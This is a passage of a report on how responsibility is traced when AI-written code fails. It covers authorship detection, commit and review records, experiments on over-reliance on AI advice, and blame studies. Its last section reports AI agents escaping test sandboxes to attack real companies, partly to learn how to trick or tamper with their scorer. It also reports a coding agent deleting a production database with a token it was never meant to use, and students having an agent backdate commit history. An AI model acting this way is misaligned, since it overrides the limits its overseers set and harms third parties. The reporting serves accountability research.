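Coding style can also help identify which model wrote a program. Bisztray and colleagues gave 4,000 programming tasks to eight models, which produced 32,000 C programs. A classifier trained on programs from two closely related models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, identified which of the two had written a new program 97.56 per cent of the time. With five models from different companies, accuracy was 95.4 per cent. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90 per cent accuracy among 20 models.

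Much of the evidence was in the comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. When asked for a program that printed one sentence, GPT-4o explained its code in comments and GPT-4.1 did not. Removing all comments from the five-model test lowered the accuracy of one standard classifier from 92.65 to 85.45 per cent. The 4,000 tasks were variations on only 300 templates, so most test programs probably closely resembled programs in the training set.

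A university that used several coding tools could use this method to work out which tool's developer to pursue. But the classifier chooses only between models, so it would attribute a file to a model even if the programmer had written all of it. The university therefore could not use it to test a developer's claim that a person wrote the division by zero.

### Files that people and models both wrote

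*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on code from newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The detector uses two copies of a small model, one trained on human code and the other on AI-generated code. For each word and symbol in a file, it compares the probabilities the two copies assign, which gives a likelihood ratio.

One version of the detector, set to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of human files, scored 86 out of 100 on files that a model had written from a description. It scored 50 on files in which a model had filled gaps in human code, compared with about 40 for labelling every file human. A model that fills a gap tends to copy the names and layout of the surrounding code, which makes its own code harder to recognise.

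Identifying which lines the AI wrote was harder still. On 19,445 files from before 2022, the detector flagged fewer than 1 per cent of files but about 17 per cent of lines, so it would flag about 170 lines in a 1,000-line program written entirely by people. Suppose the model, the programmer and a colleague were equally likely to have written the line containing 1/0, and the detector flags it. The model is then more likely than not to have written the line only if the detector catches more than about 35 per cent of AI-written lines in programs like this one.

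A test by Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, leaves in doubt whether code shows who wrote it. They took Python files from a collection released in 2019 and had models rewrite selected passages. The better of two existing detectors achieved an F1 score of 0.56 on individual lines. When the test supplied the boundaries between human and AI passages, the best score was only 0.48. Xu and colleagues' detector later reached 0.625 on individual lines, but it ranked a random AI-written line above a random human one only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Half of the AI passages were no more than two lines long, and a fault such as division by zero could easily be in a passage that short.

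### Records made during the work

In *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), programmers said they had trouble telling AI-generated code from code they had written by hand. One wanted a tool that would mark the AI's sections and show which prompts had produced them.

Some of this information may already exist. Programmers save changes in batches called commits. They often propose these in a pull request, a page where colleagues can review and approve the changes before someone merges them into the shared program. The table describes the main provenance records, with the retention periods that Farrag and Saber found in GitHub's documentation.

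| Record | What it shows | Who can change or omit it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | What changed, with an author's name and a date | Whoever makes the commit chooses the name and date; someone with enough access can replace it later | As long as the project keeps its history |
| Co-author line | Another contributor, sometimes a model | Whoever makes the commit | As long as the commit |
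| Signature on a commit | Which key signed it, and that nobody has altered it since | A key holder can leave a commit unsigned or sign a replacement | As long as the commit |
| Session log | The user's instructions and the agent's actions | Whoever stores it | Depends on the tool and the user |
| GitHub audit log | Actions on the platform, with a marker for AI agents | GitHub writes it, so programmers cannot edit it | 180 days, or 7 for events in Git, the system that stores commits |

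The same division of work between a person and an AI can be recorded under different names, depending on the tool and its settings. GitHub's Copilot agent lists itself as the author of a commit and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code lists the model as a co-author by default, but users can turn this off. When Claude Code replies to a reviewer's comment, the reply appears under the user's own account with a label in the text. Git's documentation defines no standard line for AI authorship, so a commit that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

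A signature on a commit is harder to fake than a name. Cursor's cloud agents sign every commit, and GitHub displays a badge confirming that the commit came from Cursor. But according to Farrag and Saber, this identifies the product without showing whether the person or the agent was the author.

A session log is the best evidence of who wrote a line of code, because it can contain both the request and the code the agent produced. If a commit contains a division by zero that is also in the agent's output, the programmer did not add it. If the agent's output was correct, someone changed the code before it was committed. The log may also show that the programmer told the agent to leave out safety checks.

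### Incomplete and rewritten records

Session logs are often missing, even when people are required to keep them. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with AI agents. The students had to save every session and state in each commit whether an agent had written the code. Three pairs saved no sessions. Across all the projects, only 48 per cent of the agents' commits fell within two hours of a saved session.

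The statements in the commits didn't match the students' own accounts either. Of 15 students whose commits stated where the code came from, 11 never declared writing or editing any of it by hand. Yet these 11 credited themselves with a median of 20 per cent of the code. Some may have counted their ideas as code, and others may have forgotten to declare their edits.

One pair of students falsified its commit history. The assignment required students to write a dated specification for each part of the program before writing the code. A week after the project began, one student asked an agent for specifications "created from the first day of commit in the repository". The original history had 39 commits and no specifications. The version the pair submitted had 75 commits, 22 of which added specifications. Three of these were dated before the project existed, and thirteen had timestamps ending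 in zero seconds, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

GitHub's separate activity record showed that someone had made a backup called "main before specs", overwritten the history twice and deleted the backup. The researchers recovered the original commits from GitHub.

These were students under an unusual deadline, so the figures may not apply to professional programmers. But a company facing a large claim has a stronger motive to tidy its records than a student does. A court should give more weight to a record that neither side could edit, and should obtain it quickly if it is kept for only 180 days.

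### Disclosure rules for the Linux kernel

Some software projects, including the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. LWN, a Linux news site, traces the kernel debate to a 2025 talk by the developer Sasha Levin, who had used a language model to generate a patch (a proposed change). His use of the model surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch. Levin later promised to write down the community's rules but not to enforce them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The rules arrived with Linux 7.0.

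The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. A human must add the line, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. The Linux 7.0 version also called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model version.

In July 2026 developers began to argue about that line. Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model gave companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that the name was meant to help developers find the commits a model had helped to write if a court ruled that it infringed copyright, or if it tended to introduce a particular security flaw. He could not say whether the name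 would prove useful for either purpose. Someone harmed by a fault could also use the model's name to identify which AI developer to sue.

Layton (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed removing the requirement altogether, and Brauner (2026) suggested letting each part of the kernel set its own rule. A later copy of the Linux kernel's rules has the shortened line. A missing line proves little, because at least one maintainer had been deleting these lines before accepting patches, as Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted.

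The rules were designed to help reviewers, not to settle lawsuits. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* explains that reviewers have little time and can use it better if they know which parts came from a tool. Reviewers may find it more useful to know how much the model did than to know its name. Brauner quotes a developer who suggested a scale that ended with "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". That label would be valuable evidence after a failure, but few contributors would use it.

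### Nine events, from task to release

Farrag and Saber looked for the point in the workflow where a record would show that someone had checked the AI's code. The 121 documents they collected, 14 of which were duplicates, included the documentation for GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, GitHub's pages on its controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

They divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, creating the pull request, running automated checks, reviewing, approving, merging and releasing. At each event they looked for five things:

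- authority: who may act
- execution: who acted, and under whose name
- verification: who must check the work, and whether the software insists on it
- consequence: whether the provider's terms make the provider or the user responsible
- record: what evidence remains

The tools differ most in how they control merging. Copilot's agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request. Devin's documentation only recommends a human review before merging. Claude Code blocks the merge of a pull request that no human has approved, but only in one of its modes. Farrag and Saber examined 18 controls, 15 of which stop the work until a check takes place. Thirteen of these are optional, or customers may be able to bypass them.

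A control that requires human action may not require any thought. By default, GitHub will not run certain automated checks on an agent's code until a person with the right access clicks a button. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but the checks will run even if they don't.

The providers' terms usually make the user responsible for checking the output, but none of the policy documents connects this duty to any of the nine events. Farrag and Saber also found no record, for any tool at any event, showing that the user had done this checking. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but it has no field for what the reviewer examined or whether they approved the change or only commented on it.

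Claims that something is missing from a large set of documents are easy to get wrong. Later readers refuted five of Farrag and Saber's eight specific claims of this kind, usually by finding a page the first reader had overlooked. The broader finding held up in two full readings of the tools' documentation and is probably right, but it covers only what the companies had published by August 2026. A university could require its own checklist or keep a recording of each review.

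Research on software projects suggests that detailed records of review are uncommon. Farrag and Saber cite a study in which Peralta and colleagues examined 717 pull requests from AI agents by hand. Only 15.4 per cent of the merged ones showed explicit reviewer involvement, and 5.5 per cent showed no visible interaction. Some reviewers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

Even before AI agents existed, an approval was poor evidence that the reviewer understood the code. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have found nothing wrong or may not have read it. In one study at Microsoft, only 14 per cent of review comments concerned defects. In three large open-source projects, the parts that reviewers discussed least had more defects after release.

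### Approval by software

Cursor, one of the products in the study, can approve pull requests itself. Customers set a maximum level of risk, and the software classifies each pull request and can approve those below it. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has found a problem that needs human attention. The company warns in its documentation that this process does not replace a full code review, and its terms make the user responsible for evaluating the code.

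An approval from Cursor's software may look the same as a person's. GitHub's audit log can mark an action as an agent's, but the software may act through the customer's account or a shared team account. Farrag and Saber found no page explaining whether GitHub would mark those approvals. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code reviewer approve changes too. The option is off by default.

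An approval may therefore no longer come from a person, which weakens the case for holding the approver responsible. If Cursor's software classifies the enrolment change as low risk and approves it, the programmer may never see the division by zero. The last person to make a decision may have been a manager who chose the risk level months earlier. An investigator would need to know who chose that level, what kinds of change it covered and whether anyone had tested how often the software missed faults.

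### What the records show about the enrolment failure

Suppose the university keeps its program on GitHub, an AI agent writes the change, and the programmer approves it. The program fails when enrolment opens eight months later.

| Question | Best evidence | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which change added 1/0? | Commit history | Clear, unless someone has rewritten the history |
| Did the model or the programmer write it? | Session log, compared with the commit | Clear if the log survives; otherwise the names on the commit only suggest an answer |
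| Who approved the change? | Pull request page | An account name, which may not show whether a person or an agent acted |
| Did the approver read it? | Times and review comments | Often unknown |
| Did the approver understand it? | Comments on the code itself | Usually unknown |
| Who should have caught the fault? | Contracts, job descriptions and staffing records | Not in the software records |

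Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a change was merged, nobody could tell from the documented records who had endorsed it. GitHub's audit log would have expired by then. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic, since the pull request page may still show the approval, or the university may have saved a copy of the log. The student has none of these records and would have to get them from the university or the developer.

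Approval times are better evidence that someone did not read the code than that someone did. If a programmer approved 2,000 changed lines 40 seconds after the pull request appeared, a careful review is implausible. If the approval came the next day, the programmer may have spent three hours on the code or none. The approval times for a whole month might reveal more, because a programmer who approved 200 changes a day could not have read them all.

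A name on a commit is also not good evidence that the person understands the code. In the student projects, the partner with more commits usually felt more ownership of the code but did not report knowing it better. Students read a median of 30 per cent of the generated code before committing it, and 58 per cent disagreed that they could explain any part of it to a colleague. They had little to gain from admitting this to their teachers, so the true figures may be worse.

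A comment can provide better evidence. If the programmer had asked what happens when the denominator is zero, the comment would show that they had noticed the danger. It could also make the approval look worse, because they approved the code without getting an answer. A programmer who worries about being sued might therefore prefer to write nothing.

Farrag and Saber want platforms to distinguish approvals from comments and to record that the responsible person formed a judgement before the merge. Separating approvals from comments would be easy. The record of judgement could become a box that everyone ticks, or a written explanation that the approver gets from another AI model. Pinto and colleagues suggest asking students to defend a few of their program's requirements in person, and an employer could do the same with a sample of approved changes. The employer would have to ask before a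 failure, because afterwards the programmer would have had time to learn what the code did.

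## Whether the approving human had real control, and how people assign blame

Even a record that the programmer read every line of the enrolment change would not show that they had a real chance of finding the fault. Supporters and critics of the approval rule can agree that an approver who could easily have prevented a harm should be held responsible for it, but they disagree about how often approvers are in that position. Experiments on people who work with AI advice offer some evidence on this.

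### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human with little control over a technology takes the blame for harm, which protects the technology's reputation. The term reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the reactor's water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

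Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The designers and managers had more control over the conditions of the accident than the operators did, but they received much less attention in the early news coverage.

Elish's idea covers people who are blamed for harms they had little control over, but a blamed person might have had real control. Aarons, the lawyer whose brief contained invented witnesses, took the blame but could have checked the transcript. A programmer who has to approve 200 changes a day is much more like the operators in Elish's accidents. She chose those accidents to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence of how common the pattern is.

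### How often people catch wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The advice raised their overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

The cases most relevant to an approver's responsibility are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (64.6 per cent) and gave it up in the other 17. Unlike these physicians, a programmer who reviews a model's code usually has no answer of their own to compare it with.

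The physicians also judged whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When they saw no support for a wrong AI answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more willing to see support in its sources. If the sources did cause the difference, checking them is a less reliable safeguard than the legal cases suggest, because a lawyer who looks up an invented case finds nothing, while a physician who looks up a real article may misread it as confirming the AI's answer.

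Pathologists made similar mistakes in an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates to look at. In about 7 per cent of the second judgements, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing a wrong suggestion from the AI. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

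That 7 per cent can't be compared directly with the physicians' much higher rate of 35 per cent, because the two rates are calculated differently. Rosbach and colleagues divided the harmful changes by all the AI-aided judgements, including the many in which the AI was right. Measured that way, the physicians' rate is only 2.3 per cent (17 harmful changes in 736 decisions). A hospital needs this kind of figure to know how much harm the advice does overall, but a court deciding whether a doctor could realistically have resisted a particular piece of bad advice needs the kind that gave 35 per cent.

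Hiring is a harder test, because a biased recommendation may contain no visible error. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), each participant saw two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and a fifth candidate who lacked the qualifications. People given neutral advice or none chose white and non-white candidates equally often. HR Dive reports that those given moderately biased advice favoured the same group as the AI, and that those given severely biased advice were only slightly less biased than the AI. *BiasLab* (2026), a later paper on language models in the workplace, reports that up to 90 per cent of choices went to the favoured group.

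A recruiter in this position could reject any recommendation but may have no reason to, since each recommended candidate is qualified. The bias appears only across many decisions, which the employer or the software company can compare but a single recruiter usually can't. The University of Washington also cites a survey where 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. Such a review may catch an absurd rejection but is unlikely to catch this kind of discrimination.

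### Time, effort and explanations

Critics of the approval rule often point to overwork, but the evidence only partly supports them. Rosbach and colleagues put their experts under time pressure for half the images. The experts did not abandon correct estimates more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors. Earlier research on time pressure had mixed results. A time limit on a single image is also milder than the pressure on a programmer with hundreds of changes to review.

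The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Reviewers would presumably also reject fewer bad changes if an approval page had one button for accepting a change and a long form for rejecting it.

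Developers sometimes offer explanations as the remedy, so that the approver can follow the AI's reasoning, but the results are disappointing. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the harm. Another study found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of research on this problem, explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. Pointing to the line containing 1/0 meets that condition, but explaining why a scan looks normal may not, because the doctor still has to read the scan.

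Training does not guarantee real control either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70 per cent of them did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the damage.

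Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation is also promising, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the physicians who answered first still gave up 17 correct answers. It also brings back much of the work the AI was meant to save, because a programmer who had to write the enrolment feature before looking at the model's version would hardly need the model.

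The advice in these experiments came from fairly weak systems or contained planted errors. Better models make fewer mistakes, but this may not make an approver more effective. *AI Consilium* describes trials in which doctors working with GPT-4 did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone, which suggests that their reviews removed few errors on balance. As errors become rarer, approvers also have less reason to expect one in the change they are reviewing.

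### Blame when a person and an AI share the work

The accidents Elish studied suggest that people blame the nearest human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado tested how nearly 700 British and American adults assign blame when an AI is involved. Participants read a story in which someone called Henry Brown uses an AI system and hacking empties hundreds of bank accounts, costing customers millions of dollars. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss and, separately, how much it was to blame. The versions of the story differed in who chose the crime and who carried it out. The table gives the average ratings for cause.

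| Version of the story | Person | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | Not in story |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | Not in story |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | Not in story |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank, and he does | 84 | 56 | Not in story |
| The AI asks for money, and Brown chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | Not in story |
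| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses to hack, and the developer skipped safety tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

When only one party had chosen the crime, participants rated that party as the greater cause. When one party gave the order and the other obeyed, they rated the human as the greater cause in either role. Brown, the human, scored 82 for ordering the hack and 84 for obeying an order to commit it. Carro and Lagnado think people see an obedient AI as a tool, but see an obedient human as someone who could have refused.

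Adding a careless developer lowered Brown's rating from 51 to 38 but did not significantly change the AI's. His blame rating fell from 50 to 36. These ratings fell even though the new version gave participants a reason to judge him more harshly. He had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, and the developer said it expected users to watch the system continuously. Participants still gave the developer more than twice his score. The drop is hard to generalize from, though, because it compares two separate experiments and the developer had broken the industry's standards. A developer that had tested its system properly might have taken much less of the blame.

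In these stories the nearest human was not a moral crumple zone. But Brown neither approved nor foresaw the hack, so his position differs from that of a programmer who clicks a button to approve faulty code. Participants might treat that click as a choice, in which case the programmer's rating could be closer to 82 than to 38, but the experiments don't settle this.

A fifth experiment raises doubts about how firmly people hold such judgements. Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown's rating for cause fell from 51 to 25, although his actions were the same. A defence lawyer could try to reduce a client's share of the blame by describing the software in more detail.

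### Mock jurors and radiologists

A study led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, comes closer to an approver's position because the radiologist has to make the final decision. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others learned that an AI system had also examined the scan.

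| What participants learned about the brain scan | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "normal" results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants were much more likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had given a correct warning, even though the radiologist made the same mistake each time. This is partly reasonable. A doctor who has been told where to look has a better chance of finding the bleed, so missing it may be more careless.

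However, jurors see only cases in which the AI's warning was right, because patients whose scans were healthy have no reason to sue. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags all 30 along with 120 healthy ones. Four in five of its warnings are then false, and a radiologist who looks again and dismisses one will usually be correct. Bernstein thinks that jurors were severe partly because people imagine AI is always right, and that telling them about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who disagrees with it.

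How the hospital organises the work can also affect whether people blame the radiologist. In a follow-up with 282 participants, the AI again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so participants seem to have treated the extra reading as evidence of care. AJMC (2026), a healthcare publication, notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a doctor whose AI had also missed the bleed.

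These verdicts give doctors a reason to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that a radiologist who wrongly disagrees with the AI will have the disagreement used against them, so patients may undergo unnecessary tests. Doctors would then be less free in practice to reject bad advice, and that freedom was the reason for holding them responsible.

The pressure extends beyond American juries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults judged a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. The experiment also had 248 German physicians judge the doctor, because German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor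 had accepted or rejected the advice.

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a recommendation of the standard dose than to reject it, as expected, because rejecting it meant giving an unusual dose against the AI's advice. When a doctor gave the unusual dose, the AI's agreement provided some protection for departing from normal practice in the judgment of American participants and German physicians. The Americans rated the decision 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 when it had not. The German physicians made a similar distinction, while the German public made almost none.

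### What these judgements can settle

Studies like these can help lawyers predict what a jury will do. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and these predictions can affect how much a hospital pays in a settlement. The predictions are rough, because participants read a short story alone, without hearing competing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. Bernstein's participants also judged only the radiologist's liability and could not blame the AI's developer, so the results don't show whether jurors would shift a developer's fault onto a doctor.

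There is more disagreement about whether popular judgements should also guide the law. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and jurors in negligence cases must decide what a reasonable person would have done. On that view, a rule that most people find unfair is flawed. But Brown's rating halved when the description of the software changed, and no sensible rule would halve his liability for that reason. People may also misjudge how much control someone had. The newspaper readers of 1979, for example, could not have known about the missing water gauge. Ratings of blame also don't account for who can best insure against the harm.

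### How to measure control

An employer could measure how much control a review gives by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The university could, for example, add 100 faults to proposed changes over several months without telling its programmers which changes contain them, and remove any they miss before the software is released. It could then repeat the test, giving the programmers as much time as they want.

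| Faults caught under the normal workload | Faults caught with unlimited time | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85 | Programmers can usually stop such faults, so one who misses an easy fault has a weak excuse |
| 15 | 80 | The workload prevents an effective review, so the university is mainly at fault |
| 15 | 20 | Review gives little control over such faults, and the university needs another safeguard |

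The university would need separate results for each kind of fault, because programmers might catch nearly every division by zero but hardly any mismatched currency units. The university should also count how often programmers reject good code, since a reviewer could catch all 100 faults by rejecting everything.

How often people overrule the AI doesn't reliably show whether they have real control. Chang would treat a software company as the real decision-maker if recruiters almost always follow its recommendations. But if 99 per cent of the recommendations are good, a careful recruiter will follow at least 99 per cent of them, and so will one who never reads an application. Only cases with a known right answer can distinguish the careful recruiter from the careless one.

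Researchers already use such cases in medicine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed scans from 220 women on which another radiologist or an AI had marked suspicious areas. They could confirm a mark, dismiss it or add one, and for half the cases they knew whether the marks came from a human or the AI. With this design, researchers can test whether reviewers correct an AI's mistakes as readily as a colleague's. But the sample contained a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening would, which may have made the radiologists more alert. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on about one question in eight, which is also far more often than a programmer would expect to find a serious fault. Planted faults should therefore be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them.

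Reviewers who find a fault can't prevent the harm unless they can block the change. The university should also record how many rejected changes its managers released anyway, and whether programmers who rejected a lot of code received worse appraisals. If a manager overruled a programmer who had spotted the division by zero, the manager had more control over the failure than the programmer, who had no more than someone who never saw the fault.

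## Who answers when an AI agent does something nobody asked for

When a programmer approves faulty code, a court can at least ask what a careful reviewer would have noticed. But an AI agent given a lawful task may choose a harmful way to do it and cause the damage before anyone reviews its work. Nobody requested or approved the harmful step, so it is hard to say whose contribution or approval a court should judge.

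### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He began with the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. If the machine works as the manual describes, the operator answers for how they used it, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer answers. But a machine that learns can change its own rules of behaviour, so neither can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible.

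Most of today's AI agents don't retrain themselves while they work, but the argument still applies because their developers can't list everything the agents might do.

The usual reply is that people made decisions before the harmful act. Someone chose to deploy the agent, gave it access to certain systems and left it running unsupervised. A court can judge each decision by what that person knew at the time. Someone who lets a large, excitable dog loose in a playground can hardly defend themselves by saying they couldn't predict which child it would knock over.

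*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers, Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain, to classify AI systems the way medieval English law classified dogs and wild animals. They would classify each system by how dangerous it is and whether anyone is accountable for it. They compare a city chatbot that gives bad legal advice to a Pomeranian and a system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull, both of which have owners who can pay. They compare a dangerous system that nobody controls or answers for to a wolf.

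The reply doesn't remove the gap entirely. If an operator chose a well-tested agent, gave it only the access it needed and supervised it sensibly, there may be no earlier decision to criticise. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, however, there were plenty of earlier decisions to criticise.

### Security tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

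*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises an analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, according to which about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the problems. The reason they gave most often in their reasoning logs for joining the attack was that they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers or tamper with it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found an answer, so the break-in couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

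OpenAI's staff had made several decisions that contributed to this. They ran the models with reduced safeguards and let some of them reason for far longer than customers can. They also set tasks that might have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among them.

The staff also continued testing after warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but the people leading the repair didn't know agents had been using the service to exchange messages.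 The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

In May, OpenAI might reasonably have said that it could not foresee an attack on another company, but by July that was much harder to say. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A court would also want to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

Even a detailed record of what an AI agent did may not reveal who was running it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed an intrusion at the company to an autonomous AI agent system. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible if OpenAI had not identified its own agents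 on 20 July and come forward the next day.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident. The test prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

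In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real and acted recklessly to finish their tasks. When researchers replayed part of one incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the same model took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given it internet access.

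Anthropic's change of view could matter in a lawsuit because leaving the connection open was a mistake in running the test, while a tendency to act recklessly is a fault in the model that could affect other customers. Anthropic was both developer and operator, so it would answer for either. If a bank had run the test, the bank could blame Anthropic for the model, and Anthropic could blame the bank for the connection. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise about repairs and does not admit liability.

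### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. The company's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the attached backups. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of bookings from the previous three months.

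The agent deleted the volume using an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could delete data. He blames Cursor and Railway, the company that hosted the database, and says Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions.

Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, while deletions requested directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and added the same delay for software requests.

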